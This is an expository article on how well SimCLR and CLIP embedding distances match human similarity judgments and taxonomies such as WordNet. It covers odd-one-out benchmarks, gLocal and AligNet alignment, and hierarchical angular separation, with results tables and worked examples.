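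*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used this task to compare people with dozens of trained networks. In each triplet, the two images whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity counted as the most similar pair, and the third counted as the odd one out. The score is the share of triplets in which the person chose the same odd one out. The procedure involves no training on human answers, so it tests the distances as they are.

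The tests used h, the input to the projection head, for SimCLR, and the shared space of images and texts for CLIP. For networks trained on labels, they used whichever of the last two layers scored better. Earlier layers did worse in the networks that were checked, but this does not hold for every kind of similarity. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, in vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches) trained on image-text pairs, the middle layers match people's perception of shapes better than the last layer does.

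### How SimCLR and CLIP scored

The table below gives the 2022 results for several networks, along with their accuracy at naming ImageNet objects. The raw score for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP comes from a follow-up, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives the scores after applying a linear map fitted to human answers, which the next part explains.

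| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, raw | Odd-one-out, after map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| SwAV | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 52.8% | 59.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on labels | 76.9% | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |

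SimCLR's 47.3% is well above chance, but only about two-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. CLIP's score depends heavily on the version. Its ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, did best of the CLIP models on ImageNet, but its raw cosines matched human judgments slightly less often than SimCLR's did. Both scored lower than AlexNet, a much older and smaller network trained on labels.

MoCo-v2, Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg all learn from altered copies of unlabelled images, as SimCLR does. Of the five, only SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also push non-matches apart. They scored about five points higher than Barlow Twins and SwAV, and also beat VICReg. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting matches with non-matches improves agreement with people. This is plausible, but the five networks were ready-made and their training recipes also differ in other ways.

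Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy barely predicted the odd-one-out score (correlation 0.099), and among CLIP and similar models the relationship was negative. The triplet format doesn't explain the weak correlation. Muttenthaler and colleagues also built triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, by taking two images from one group and the third from another. On these triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. Networks that classify well therefore tend to place members of the same broad group together, but people's choices depend on more than group membership.

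A network's loss and training data affected its score, but its size and architecture made no consistent difference. The same pattern appeared in two smaller datasets of 118 and 144 photographs. For each dataset, 20 people had arranged the photographs on a screen, placing similar ones closer together. The comparison with these datasets used RSA, which correlates similarity matrices.

Agreement with human judgments also varies by concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a statistical model fitted to the human answers, which describes each object by 45 properties such as being an animal or a vehicle. VICE matches about 64% of human choices. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and sorted them by the property that best accounts for the similarity of the chosen pair. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' embeddings,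 while sport and royalty were hard, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP and similar models represented animals well, but their raw cosines on vehicles were among the worst of any network.

These results are from 2022, and later tests show that newer models have improved on some of them. For SimCLR and the original CLIP, they remain a direct test of the claim that nearer images are more similar. Nearness predicts human judgments better than chance, but a single comparison of three images often doesn't match them.

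### What a linear map can recover

A low score could mean that the embedding lacks the information people use, or that the information is there but has too little effect on the distances. To find out which, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied every embedding x by a square matrix W and chose W to fit human answers. The similarity of images i and j becomes

S(i, j) = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ)

The probability that a and b are the most similar pair in a triplet of images i, j and k is then

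p(a, b) = exp S(a, b) / Σ exp S

where Σ adds up the exponentials for all three possible pairs.

Fitting minimises the average of −log p over the pairs people chose, plus a penalty λ‖W‖² that keeps the entries of W small. The first term has the same form as InfoNCE, except that the candidates are the three pairs in a triplet and a person's answer determines which is correct.

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for animal or vehicle and another for the brightness of the background. A dog is at (1, 3), a cat at (1, −3) and a truck at (−1, 3). The cosine is 0.8 between the dog and the truck and −0.8 between the dog and the cat, so the cat is the odd one out. If W divides brightness by 10, the dog moves to (1, 0.3), the cat to (1, −0.3) and the truck to (−1, 0.3). The dog and the cat are now the closest pair, with a probability of 77%. W changes the result by making the background count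 for less, without adding any information to the embedding.

Such a map might memorise the human answers, since W has about 590,000 entries for CLIP's ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects, not just the triplets, into a training set and a test set, so that the map was tested only on objects that appeared in none of its training triplets. They discarded every triplet that mixed the two sets, which left about 433,000 triplets for training and 54,000 for testing.

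On these held-out objects, SimCLR's score rose from 47.3% to 56.4%, and that of CLIP's ViT-L/14 rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, which is about four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. The maps also improved agreement on the two datasets of arranged photographs, although they were not fitted to any answers from those datasets. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain much of the information people use to judge similarity, but the raw distances weight it wrongly.

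The need for reweighting is less surprising for SimCLR, because its loss never compares h vectors directly. CLIP's loss acts on the angles in its shared space, but those angles still needed reweighting.

A linear map helps some embeddings more than others. SwAV reached only 51.8%, below AlexNet, although SwAV is much more accurate on ImageNet. CLIP and similar models all scored between about 60% and 61.5%, though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues took this as a sign that more data alone would not close the gap to VICE's 64%. They did not test nonlinear maps, which might raise the scores further.

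### A comparison with the same training data

The SimCLR and CLIP models in the table were trained on very different data, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the loss. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compares versions trained on the same set of about 15 million image-text pairs. One version used CLIP's loss, one used SimCLR's loss on the images alone, and one used both losses.

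Demircan and colleagues tested learning instead of direct judgments of similarity. In one experiment, 91 people saw 120 THINGS photographs one by one and decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was, and people found out after each choice whether they were right. In the other experiment, 82 people repeatedly chose between two photographs with different rewards. For each network, the researchers trained a linear model on the embeddings of the photographs seen so far, then used its estimates to predict the person's next choice.

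The CLIP versions predicted people's choices better than the SimCLR versions at every model size, and the versions trained with both losses did best. But the SimCLR embeddings separated different kinds of object more clearly and were closer, as measured by CKA, to the human-derived properties behind the hidden rules. An embedding can therefore match those properties more closely overall and still be worse for predicting what people learn. Captions may also give CLIP more information per image, as Demircan and colleagues point out, so even this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the loss.

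### Correcting the broad arrangement without losing the neighbours

Fitting a linear map only to human similarity judgments can change which images are nearest neighbours and lower classification accuracy. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the nearest neighbour of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in CLIP's ViT-L/14 before and after applying such a map. The nearest neighbour stayed the same for just 12.2% of the images. Average accuracy at classifying images from five examples per class fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

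This happens because a triplet of objects drawn at random from 1,854 rarely includes two similar ones, so people's answers depend mostly on broad categories such as animal, food or tool. Preserving the difference between two breeds of dog doesn't improve the fit, and the penalty on large entries tends to shrink any direction that doesn't help predict the answers.

Their remedy, the gLocal transform, changes the fit in two ways. First, the penalty pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead of towards zero. Such a multiple would leave every cosine unchanged. Second, an added term preserves neighbourhoods. It converts each image's cosines with all other images into probabilities, as InfoNCE does, in both the original and transformed spaces, and penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities. Close neighbours have by far the highest probabilities, so the term mainly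 protects them.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | Human answers only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Nearest neighbour preserved | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy from five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The broad arrangement people prefer is therefore compatible with most of CLIP's own neighbourhoods, apparently because the two depend largely on different directions in the space. When compared by CKA, the gLocal version resembled the space fitted only to human answers in the ten directions along which the embeddings vary most, and the original CLIP in the other 758. Much of CLIP's mismatch with human judgments thus seems to come from a few directions of large variation.

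Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that contrastive training causes the problem, because moving a group of images that is already far from all others hardly changes the loss. This fits the gradient of InfoNCE, which at CLIP's low temperature concentrates almost all of the repulsion on the nearest non-matches. They also conjecture that the broad arrangement may be partly left over from the random initial weights.

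As a check, they fitted the transform to false answers, in which the odd one out was always an object the person had not chosen. This either left the embeddings unchanged or made them much worse for classification, so the benefit seems to come from the human judgments. But in the learning experiments of Demircan and colleagues, the gLocal transform improved predictions of people's choices for only some networks, even though those experiments also used THINGS photographs.

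### Newer models and three levels of similarity

THINGS mostly tests broad differences. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels. Each triplet contains either three broadly different things, three things from the same category, or two members of one category and an outsider.

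They tested newer networks, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learns from images and texts as CLIP does but with a different loss. The main results did not include SimCLR or the original CLIP. They also used a method called AligNet to produce an aligned version of each network. For this, they first used THINGS to fit a linear map to one large network, which brought it to 61.7%. They used this network, the teacher, to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, drew new triplets from the clusters, and used the teacher to assign a probability to each possible answer. They then retrained the other networks to reproduce these probabilities. Unlike the gLocal transform, this retraining changes the encoder itself.

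| Kind of triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one category, one outsider | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some scores exceed the agreement among people because Levels compares a network with the majority answer to each triplet. A network that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, while a typical person, who sometimes disagrees with the majority, would not. (The THINGS score counts individual answers, so there the ceiling really is a ceiling.)

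Before alignment, the networks were good at telling members of a category from outsiders but much worse at judging which of several unrelated things are more alike. In one network trained on labels, for example, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after alignment they lay near other animals. Within a single category, only one network, the first version of DINO, came close to the agreement among people, and the rest scored 58% or less. These scores are weaker than one would expect from Muttenthaler and colleagues' summary, which suggests that the networks failed to capture broad relationships but kept local similarity intact.

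The newer networks thus had much the same weakness as those of 2022. Even DINOv2, the best of them on broad differences, reached only 57.4% before alignment. Two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, but did clearly worse than the aligned ones.

Alignment also helped within categories, which the 2024 preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* describes as surprising, since THINGS contains little information about such fine differences. It also made the size of the differences between similarities more meaningful. People take longer over triplets they find difficult, so one would expect them to be slow when a network's three similarities are nearly equal and its answer is therefore uncertain. For triplets of broadly different things, the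 correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's response times was between about 0 and 0.18 before alignment and around 0.5 after it. In an unaligned network, a narrow margin between two cosines is therefore a poor guide to whether people would find the choice hard.

### The same answer for different reasons

Two systems can agree on the odd one out without relying on the same properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, therefore compared the properties themselves. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices from the embeddings of VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet labels, and fitted VICE separately to these choices and to the human ones. VICE describes each object by a few properties with values of zero or more, so properties cannot cancel out. The fits produced 68 properties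 in total for people and 70 for VGG-16.

Two raters classified each property as visual ("round", "green"), semantic ("food-related") or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. The human properties were mostly semantic, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed.

The similarity matrices rebuilt from the two sets of properties had a correlation of 0.55. The 2024 preprint of *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* reports correlations of up to 0.80 for the best-matched pairs of properties. But even closely matched properties differed in content. The human property for animals was high for all animals, whereas its counterpart in VGG-16 was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

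The preprint includes the same ratings for CLIP. CLIP's properties were less visual than VGG-16's but still more visual than people's, despite its training on captions. If a photograph of a lizard lies near one of a leaf in CLIP's embedding space, the reason may be a shared colour or texture as easily as a shared meaning, and the cosine alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Tversky's objection

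All these tests assume that human judgments of similarity behave like distances, so that a better arrangement of points would match them better. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected this assumption in 1977. Distance and cosine are the same from A to B as from B to A, but human judgments can be asymmetric. People more readily say that a portrait resembles its sitter than that the sitter resembles the portrait. Tversky also argued that similarity depends on context, while the distance between two fixed points does not change when a third object is added.

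Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances can still predict human judgments very well if each context may weight the dimensions differently. In such a model the distance between objects i and j is

d(i, j) = √( Σₘ wₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)² )

where xᵢₘ is the position of object i on dimension m and the weight wₘ reflects how much attention that dimension gets. The positions stay fixed and only the weights change. This answers the objection about context, but not the one about asymmetry, since exchanging i and j leaves d the same.

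The linear map fitted to THINGS is also a reweighting, but it uses the same weights for every comparison. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights depend on an additional image, the context. In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. If the context is a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

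Two coordinates are enough to reproduce this switch. The first stands for animals and the second for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cart has a similarity of 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the presence of a deer doubles the weight of the animal coordinate, the cart's similarity with the dog rises to 1.2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out, even though the embeddings are unchanged.

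In the full model, the similarity of two images i and j in context c is xᵢᵀA꜀xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' embeddings after a fixed linear map and rescaling to length 1. A small network computes the matrix A꜀ from the embedding of the context image. A꜀ can weight any direction in the space, whereas Nosofsky's weights apply to a given set of dimensions.

Born and colleagues tested DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels, each with and without AligNet. They report that context raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% in relative terms. For SigLIP with AligNet, for example, accuracy rose from 59.5% with a fixed map to 68.5% with context, a gain of 9 percentage points. Context helped the networks that AligNet had already brought closer to human judgment about as much as it helped the others, so a better fixed map does not remove the need for context.

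However, the way Born and colleagues built their triplets probably favours context. The data come from an earlier experiment in which people saw an image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen images with one the person had passed over, which they treated as the odd one out, and used the central image as the context. The "correct" answer therefore depends by construction on similarity to the central image, and a model without access to that image lacks information that the person had. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the third, a comparison the participants were not asked to make. The experiment shows that fixed embeddings contain enough information to adapt to a context, but the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary odd-one-out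 judgments.

### Similarity within one narrow domain

Everyday nouns hardly describe how rocks differ, so rocks are a harder test for a model trained on captions. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 photographs of rocks in 30 geological categories. Earlier work had collected people's ratings of how similar pairs of these rocks are and placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space so that the order of the distances matched the ratings as closely as possible. Seven of the dimensions correspond to properties such as lightness, grain size and shininess.

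Sanders and colleagues built equivalent spaces from two kinds of model. They computed distances between image embeddings, mainly from EVA02-E/14-plus, a large model that another group trained with CLIP's method. They also gave generative models such as GPT-4o two photographs at once and asked for a similarity rating from 1 to 9. Only the embedding distances are relevant to the distance claim, because a generative model processes both images together and can compare them directly, which no fixed embedding allows.

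After rotating and rescaling each space to fit the human one, they measured the correlation along each dimension.

| Source of the space | Lightness | Grain size | Red-green hue | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type embeddings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 trained on labels | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o ratings | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B ratings | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

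Distances between CLIP-type embeddings reflect lightness and grain size well but hardly reflect hue. The embeddings may still contain information about hue. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight before fitting it to the human space, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Reducing a space to eight dimensions can evidently discard a property that has little effect on distance, and this may have happened with CLIP.

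They then used each space to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 photographs. They made the predictions with Nosofsky's model of categorisation, in which a rock is more likely to be put in a category the closer it lies to the category's known members. With equal weights for all eight dimensions, the space from CLIP-type embeddings accounted for 72.9% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for the space from human ratings and 89.5% for the one from GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings may have given better predictions than the human ratings because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings.

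When the model could weight each dimension separately and also use five more properties that people had rated, the gap nearly closed, with the CLIP-type embeddings at 89.0% and the human space at 92.1%. Some of that improvement must come from the five added properties, so this result does not show how much reweighting alone would achieve.

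## Tests against category trees

Similarity judgments take a lot of work to collect, and a published taxonomy is an easier standard to use. It classes a labrador as a dog and a dog as an animal, but a truck as neither. If distance in the embedding space reflects category, a labrador should lie nearer to other dogs than to trucks. However, a taxonomy groups things by what they are rather than how they look. It puts dolphins with bats instead of sharks, so a vision model's distances may reasonably differ from it.

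### SimCLR's classes, layer by layer

The simplest tree has one level of classes below the root. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR to one trained on labels, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In both networks, linear probes trained at each layer classified images more accurately at deeper layers.

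They also compared each layer's similarity matrix with an ideal one that depends only on whether two images share a class. In SimCLR, the CKA between the two rose throughout the encoder, then fell after the first layer of the projection head. Class structure is therefore stronger near h than at z, where the loss applies. This fits the earlier finding that probes classify objects more accurately from h.

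The ideal matrix gives a cat and a dog the same similarity as a cat and a truck, so CKA with that matrix does not measure agreement with a taxonomy. Suppose an embedding places each of four equally common classes at its own point. The cosine is 0.8 between cat and dog and between car and truck, and 0 between every other pair. Most people would find this arrangement sensible, but its CKA with the ideal matrix is only 0.70.

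Grigg and colleagues compared the two networks and found that their intermediate layers had similar matrices, while the last group of layers diverged rapidly. To see what SimCLR's last layers were learning, they altered every test image in two random ways and computed the CKA between the two altered sets. In SimCLR, CKA rose with depth, most sharply in the last few layers. In the network trained on labels, CKA fell until the last group of layers, even though the alterations used for that network were milder. Grigg and colleagues conclude that SimCLR classifies well because of what its intermediate layers learn about classes, not because its final arrangement resembles that of a network trained on labels.

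The divergence could arise because SimCLR pushes photographs of different dogs apart or because training on labels pulls them together. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) separated the two effects in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained ResNet-50s by SimCLR's method, with a slightly modified loss, and gave every network the same initial weights and the same batches. For one network, they used labels only to remove images of the anchor's class from its non-matches. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, its embeddings had a CKA of 0.87 with those of the network trained without labels. For another, they also counted all images of a class as matches, and its CKA with the network trained without labels was 0.043.

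Pushing apart photographs of different dogs therefore seems to matter little. Such pairs are rare in a varied dataset. With 200 equally common classes, only about one non-match in 200 shares the anchor's class. As expected, the agreement was weaker in datasets with fewer classes, where such pairs are more common. It also declined when training continued much longer.

Luthra and colleagues also measured how well images can be classified by distance alone. Their nearest-average test assigns each image to the class whose average embedding is closest, so unlike a probe, it can't give some directions more weight than others. The table shows accuracy on test images.

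| Dataset | No labels, nearest average | No labels, probe | Classes pulled together, nearest average | Classes pulled together, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 65.7% | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 60.8% | 65.3% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 40.6% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 48.7% |

Distances alone, without labels, recover most of what a probe can find, but they fall 11 points short on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two networks' scores on the nearest-average test differ by only eight points, although their similarity matrices are almost unrelated. Evidently, two networks can sort images by class similarly well and still arrange most of them differently relative to one another.

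### From classes to broader groups

CIFAR-100 has two levels of categories, with its 100 classes sorted into 20 broader groups. The fish group, for example, contains sharks, rays, trout, flatfish and aquarium fish. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) tested both levels and a third, finer one, in which the altered copies of each photograph form their own class. They mostly used VICReg instead of SimCLR. VICReg's embeddings clustered by photograph early in training, and nearest-average accuracy at that level came close to 100%. Clustering by class kept improving throughout training, and accuracy at that level reached about 41%.

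Accuracy improved relatively more in the deeper layers for probes of the 20 groups than for probes of the 100 classes. Ben-Shaul and colleagues repeated the probe tests with SimCLR and found a similar pattern across layers and training time, with slightly lower accuracy. But accurate group probes are weak evidence of a category tree. If an embedding has more coordinates than there are classes and keeps the classes well apart, a probe can usually learn any grouping of them, even an arbitrary one that puts sharks with tractors.

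A stricter test derives the groups from the embeddings. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, trained SimCLR on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 50, which belong to ten different groups. For every pair of new classes, they averaged the embeddings of ten images per class and assigned the remaining images to the nearer average. They took a high error rate to mean that two classes lie close together, and merged the closest classes step by step until ten clusters remained.

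Most clusters corresponded to one of the ten published groups, and even the poorer ones rarely mixed artefacts with natural things. The SimCLR network also produced a clear reptile cluster, but a network trained on labels did not. So SimCLR's distances reflect some of the category tree's groupings broader than individual classes, even for kinds of object absent from training.

However, the best match came from an early convolutional layer, and agreement was high at every depth. Colour and texture may explain part of this agreement. Kataoka and colleagues used a network trained on labels, so their comparison doesn't show how well an untrained network or the raw pixels would have done.

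### Hierarchical angular separation in CLIP

*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests CLIP with these missing baselines and a much deeper tree. The tree comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the tree's leaves, and concepts such as "dog" and "animal" lie above them. Each concept's image embedding is the average embedding of all photographs that belong to the concept. Its text embedding is usually the embedding of the concept's name.

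Hierarchical angular separation holds if every concept is more similar to everything below it in the tree than to anything on another branch. In symbols,

cos(h_u, h_v) > cos(h_u, h_w)

for every concept u that has descendants, every descendant v of u, and every w that is neither u itself nor above or below it. Concepts above u do not count, since "dog" may reasonably lie close to "animal".

Trained embeddings satisfy most but not all of these inequalities, so Nguyen and colleagues count the failures. The violation percentage of a concept u is the share of concepts on other branches that are at least as similar to u as its least similar descendant is. Consider a tree with "thing" at the root, "dog", "cat" and "truck" below it, and "labrador" below "dog". Suppose their text embeddings lie on a circle, with "dog" at 10 degrees.

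| Concept | Position in the tree | Angle | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| labrador | below "dog" | 40° | 0.87 |
| cat | another branch | 30° | 0.94 |
| truck | another branch | 100° | 0 |

"Cat" is more similar to "dog" than "labrador" is, while "truck" is less similar, so one of the two concepts on other branches breaks the order and the violation percentage for "dog" is 50%. If "dog" also had a descendant "poodle" at 115 degrees, with a cosine of −0.26, both "cat" and "truck" would break the order and the percentage would be 100%. When they measure real models, Nguyen and colleagues ignore roughly the least similar 5% of descendants so that a single outlier doesn't determine the result.

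The image average for "dog" includes the same labrador photographs as the average for "labrador", so the two are similar whatever the encoder does. Even random vectors had only 1.19% violations when the averages shared images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split each class's photographs in half, then computed u from one half and the concepts compared with it from the other.

The control was a shuffled tree, which had the same shape but with the classes assigned to random leaves. The table gives average violation percentages for images, and its CLIP results are for the ViT-L/14 version.

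| Embedding | WordNet's tree | Shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.93% |
| Untrained CLIP | 27.88% | 56.80% |
| Raw pixels | 26.51% | 50.95% |
| Random vectors | 76.02% | 76.33% |

Chance is far above 50% because a descendant near the bottom of the ranking sets the threshold. If a concept has three descendants and all cosines are random, an average of three-quarters of the other concepts will rank above the lowest of the three.

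Trained CLIP has only 32.93% violations even on a shuffled tree, whose categories are meaningless. The average of a category that combines labradors with teapots still lies between the two classes, so both may be closer to it than most other classes are. This requires only that photographs within a class resemble one another. CLIP's 2.95% on the WordNet tree should therefore be compared with its 32.93% on the shuffled tree rather than with the 76% for random vectors. The elevenfold difference is good evidence that the positions of the classes follow WordNet's hierarchy.

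The result also held for a separate taxonomy of 200 bird species, where trained CLIP had 3.8% violations, against 41.2% when shuffled. It held again when Nguyen and colleagues gave each child concept equal weight in its parent's average, regardless of how many images each child had.

### What raw pixels already contain

Raw pixels follow the tree much better than chance, with about half as many violations as on their shuffled tree. Nguyen and colleagues only resized, cropped and rescaled the photographs and wrote each one out as a list of 150,528 numbers. Part of the order in CLIP's image embeddings therefore comes from the photographs. Why photographs have this order remains an open question, but related classes may share average colours and layouts, since fish often appear against blue water and vehicles on grey roads. An untrained encoder roughly preserves this order, with 28% violations,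 and training reduces this to 3%. The pixels may also contribute to SimCLR's clusters.

The pixel result is based on averages, though, and is weak evidence about single photographs. Each half of an ImageNet class holds about 640 images, and averaging that many reduces random variation about 25-fold. A faint difference in typical colour between animals and vehicles can then determine the order of the averages, even if it doesn't help predict the neighbours of any one picture.

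A test on individual photographs gave a similar result. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 520 adults learned made-up words from one or three photographs, then picked other photographs that the words could also name. The analysis included only choices within the same domain as the examples and controlled for how closely related the items were in the taxonomy. With an untrained ResNet-50, the odds that people would pick a photograph fell to about a third with each additional standard deviation of distance from the average of the examples, whereas with raw pixels the odds rose slightly with distance.

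Eight trained encoders, including a CLIP-type model, all gave lower odds at greater distances, but the effect was weaker in two of them than in the untrained network. The untrained network was much worse at matching human similarity judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.39 to 0.70 for seven of the eight trained encoders. Embeddings can therefore follow a taxonomy on average even when their individual distances match human judgment poorly.

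### How captions can carry the order to text

Text embeddings don't start with this advantage, because nothing in the spelling of "labrador" suggests "dog". Nguyen and colleagues found many violations in the text embeddings of an untrained CLIP but few in those of trained versions, so training must create this order, even though CLIP's loss contains no taxonomy.

They explain this by the differing generality of captions. A photograph of a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The images captioned "dog" then include both labradors and corgis, and training pulls the text "dog" towards their average. Here the positions of the images influence those of the texts, whereas in the earlier example the shared caption "animal" linked images of dogs and cats.

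To prove that this works, Nguyen and colleagues keep the image embeddings fixed and let every text embedding a move freely, without a text encoder. They start with a simpler loss than InfoNCE. It falls as the dot products between a text and its own images grow, and rises with the dot products of mismatched pairs. A penalty of (λ/2)‖a‖² keeps the text embeddings from growing without limit. This makes the loss quadratic in each text embedding, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best position exactly. Apart from random variation among the images, the embedding of concept k points in the direction

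μ_k − ξ_k μ

where μ_k is the average image embedding for concept k, μ is the average for all images, and ξ_k is a positive number that is larger for rarer captions.

The embedding of the text "dog" points towards the average dog image, shifted away from the average of everything. A small shift can't reverse the order of two clearly different similarities. For example, if the average dog image has a cosine of 0.9 with the average labrador and 0.5 with the average truck, the margin is 0.4. If the shift changes that margin by at most 0.3, the text "dog" is still closer to "labrador" than to "truck".

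By the theorem, each concept's violation percentage in the text embeddings is at most the percentage of other-branch concepts that break the order among the images or come within a margin τ of breaking it. τ depends on the sizes of the shift and the random variation, relative to the length of the shortest average. A similar bound holds for InfoNCE if λ is large enough, because the text embeddings are then so short that all candidates get nearly equal probabilities and InfoNCE behaves like the simpler loss.

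Unlike this model, CLIP trains both encoders at once and rescales embeddings to length 1 instead of penalising their length. Because the proof keeps the images fixed, it can't explain why the images' own violations fall from 28% to 3%. It also assumes that each caption covers the classes below it evenly, so "dog" must accompany as many photographs of labradors as of corgis. Captions on the internet are unlikely to be so balanced, and few people would caption a photograph of a dog "mammal".

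The theorem guarantees nothing for real ImageNet averages, because τ exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines. But the proof allows each embedding to shift in the worst possible direction, whereas the actual shifts all follow the same line and largely cancel out in comparisons of cosines. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed the best text embeddings for the simpler loss and counted their violations. They then repeated this after shuffling the general captions among the images, keeping each caption's frequency the same.

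| Fixed image embeddings | Images | Text, correct captions | Text, shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained CLIP | 2.95% | 9.58% | 54.06% |
| Untrained CLIP | 25.55% | 27.11% | 61.63% |

The untrained image figure is slightly lower than before because this test did not split the photographs. Most of the order carries over, although trained CLIP's text embeddings have about three times as many violations as its image embeddings. With shuffled captions, most of the order disappears, so it depends on which captions are paired with which images, not only on how common each caption is.

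Nguyen and colleagues also trained both encoders of a smaller CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, with captions they made from WordNet names. Text violations were lowest when the captions varied in generality and remained high when the general captions were shuffled. Violations also fell somewhat when every caption named only the most specific class. In the simplified model, concepts that never appear in captions all end up with the same text embedding, so this improvement must come from something else. A real text encoder may benefit from shared words, such as the "fox" in "red fox" and "Arctic fox".

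### Trees built from CLIP-type embeddings

Testing embeddings against an existing tree doesn't show which tree clustering them would produce. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, built trees from 13 CLIP-type models on four image datasets. They averaged the embeddings of each class, repeatedly merged the most similar classes or groups, and compared the resulting trees with published taxonomies. In one example, the tree built from SigLIP's image embeddings grouped birds with deer.

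A low violation percentage is compatible with such odd groupings. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the average category has about 1,350 concepts on other branches, so 2.95% is still about 40 concepts. Merging depends on the closest neighbours, so a few misplaced concepts can change the tree.

Across the models, image embeddings separated classes better, but text embeddings produced trees closer to the human taxonomies. Schwalbe and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy at caption-based classification and agreement with those taxonomies. If the order in text embeddings came only from images, their trees should be no better than the image trees, as with the computed text embeddings for trained CLIP. The captions probably also contribute, for instance through words that often occur together.

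## Tests for consistent directions between embeddings

Comparisons with human judgments and category trees test the distance claim. The displacement claim, that a change such as clean to dirty moves every embedding in the same way, needs separate tests. Editing an embedding by adding a "dirty" vector relies on this claim, as does much work with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few learned concept vectors.

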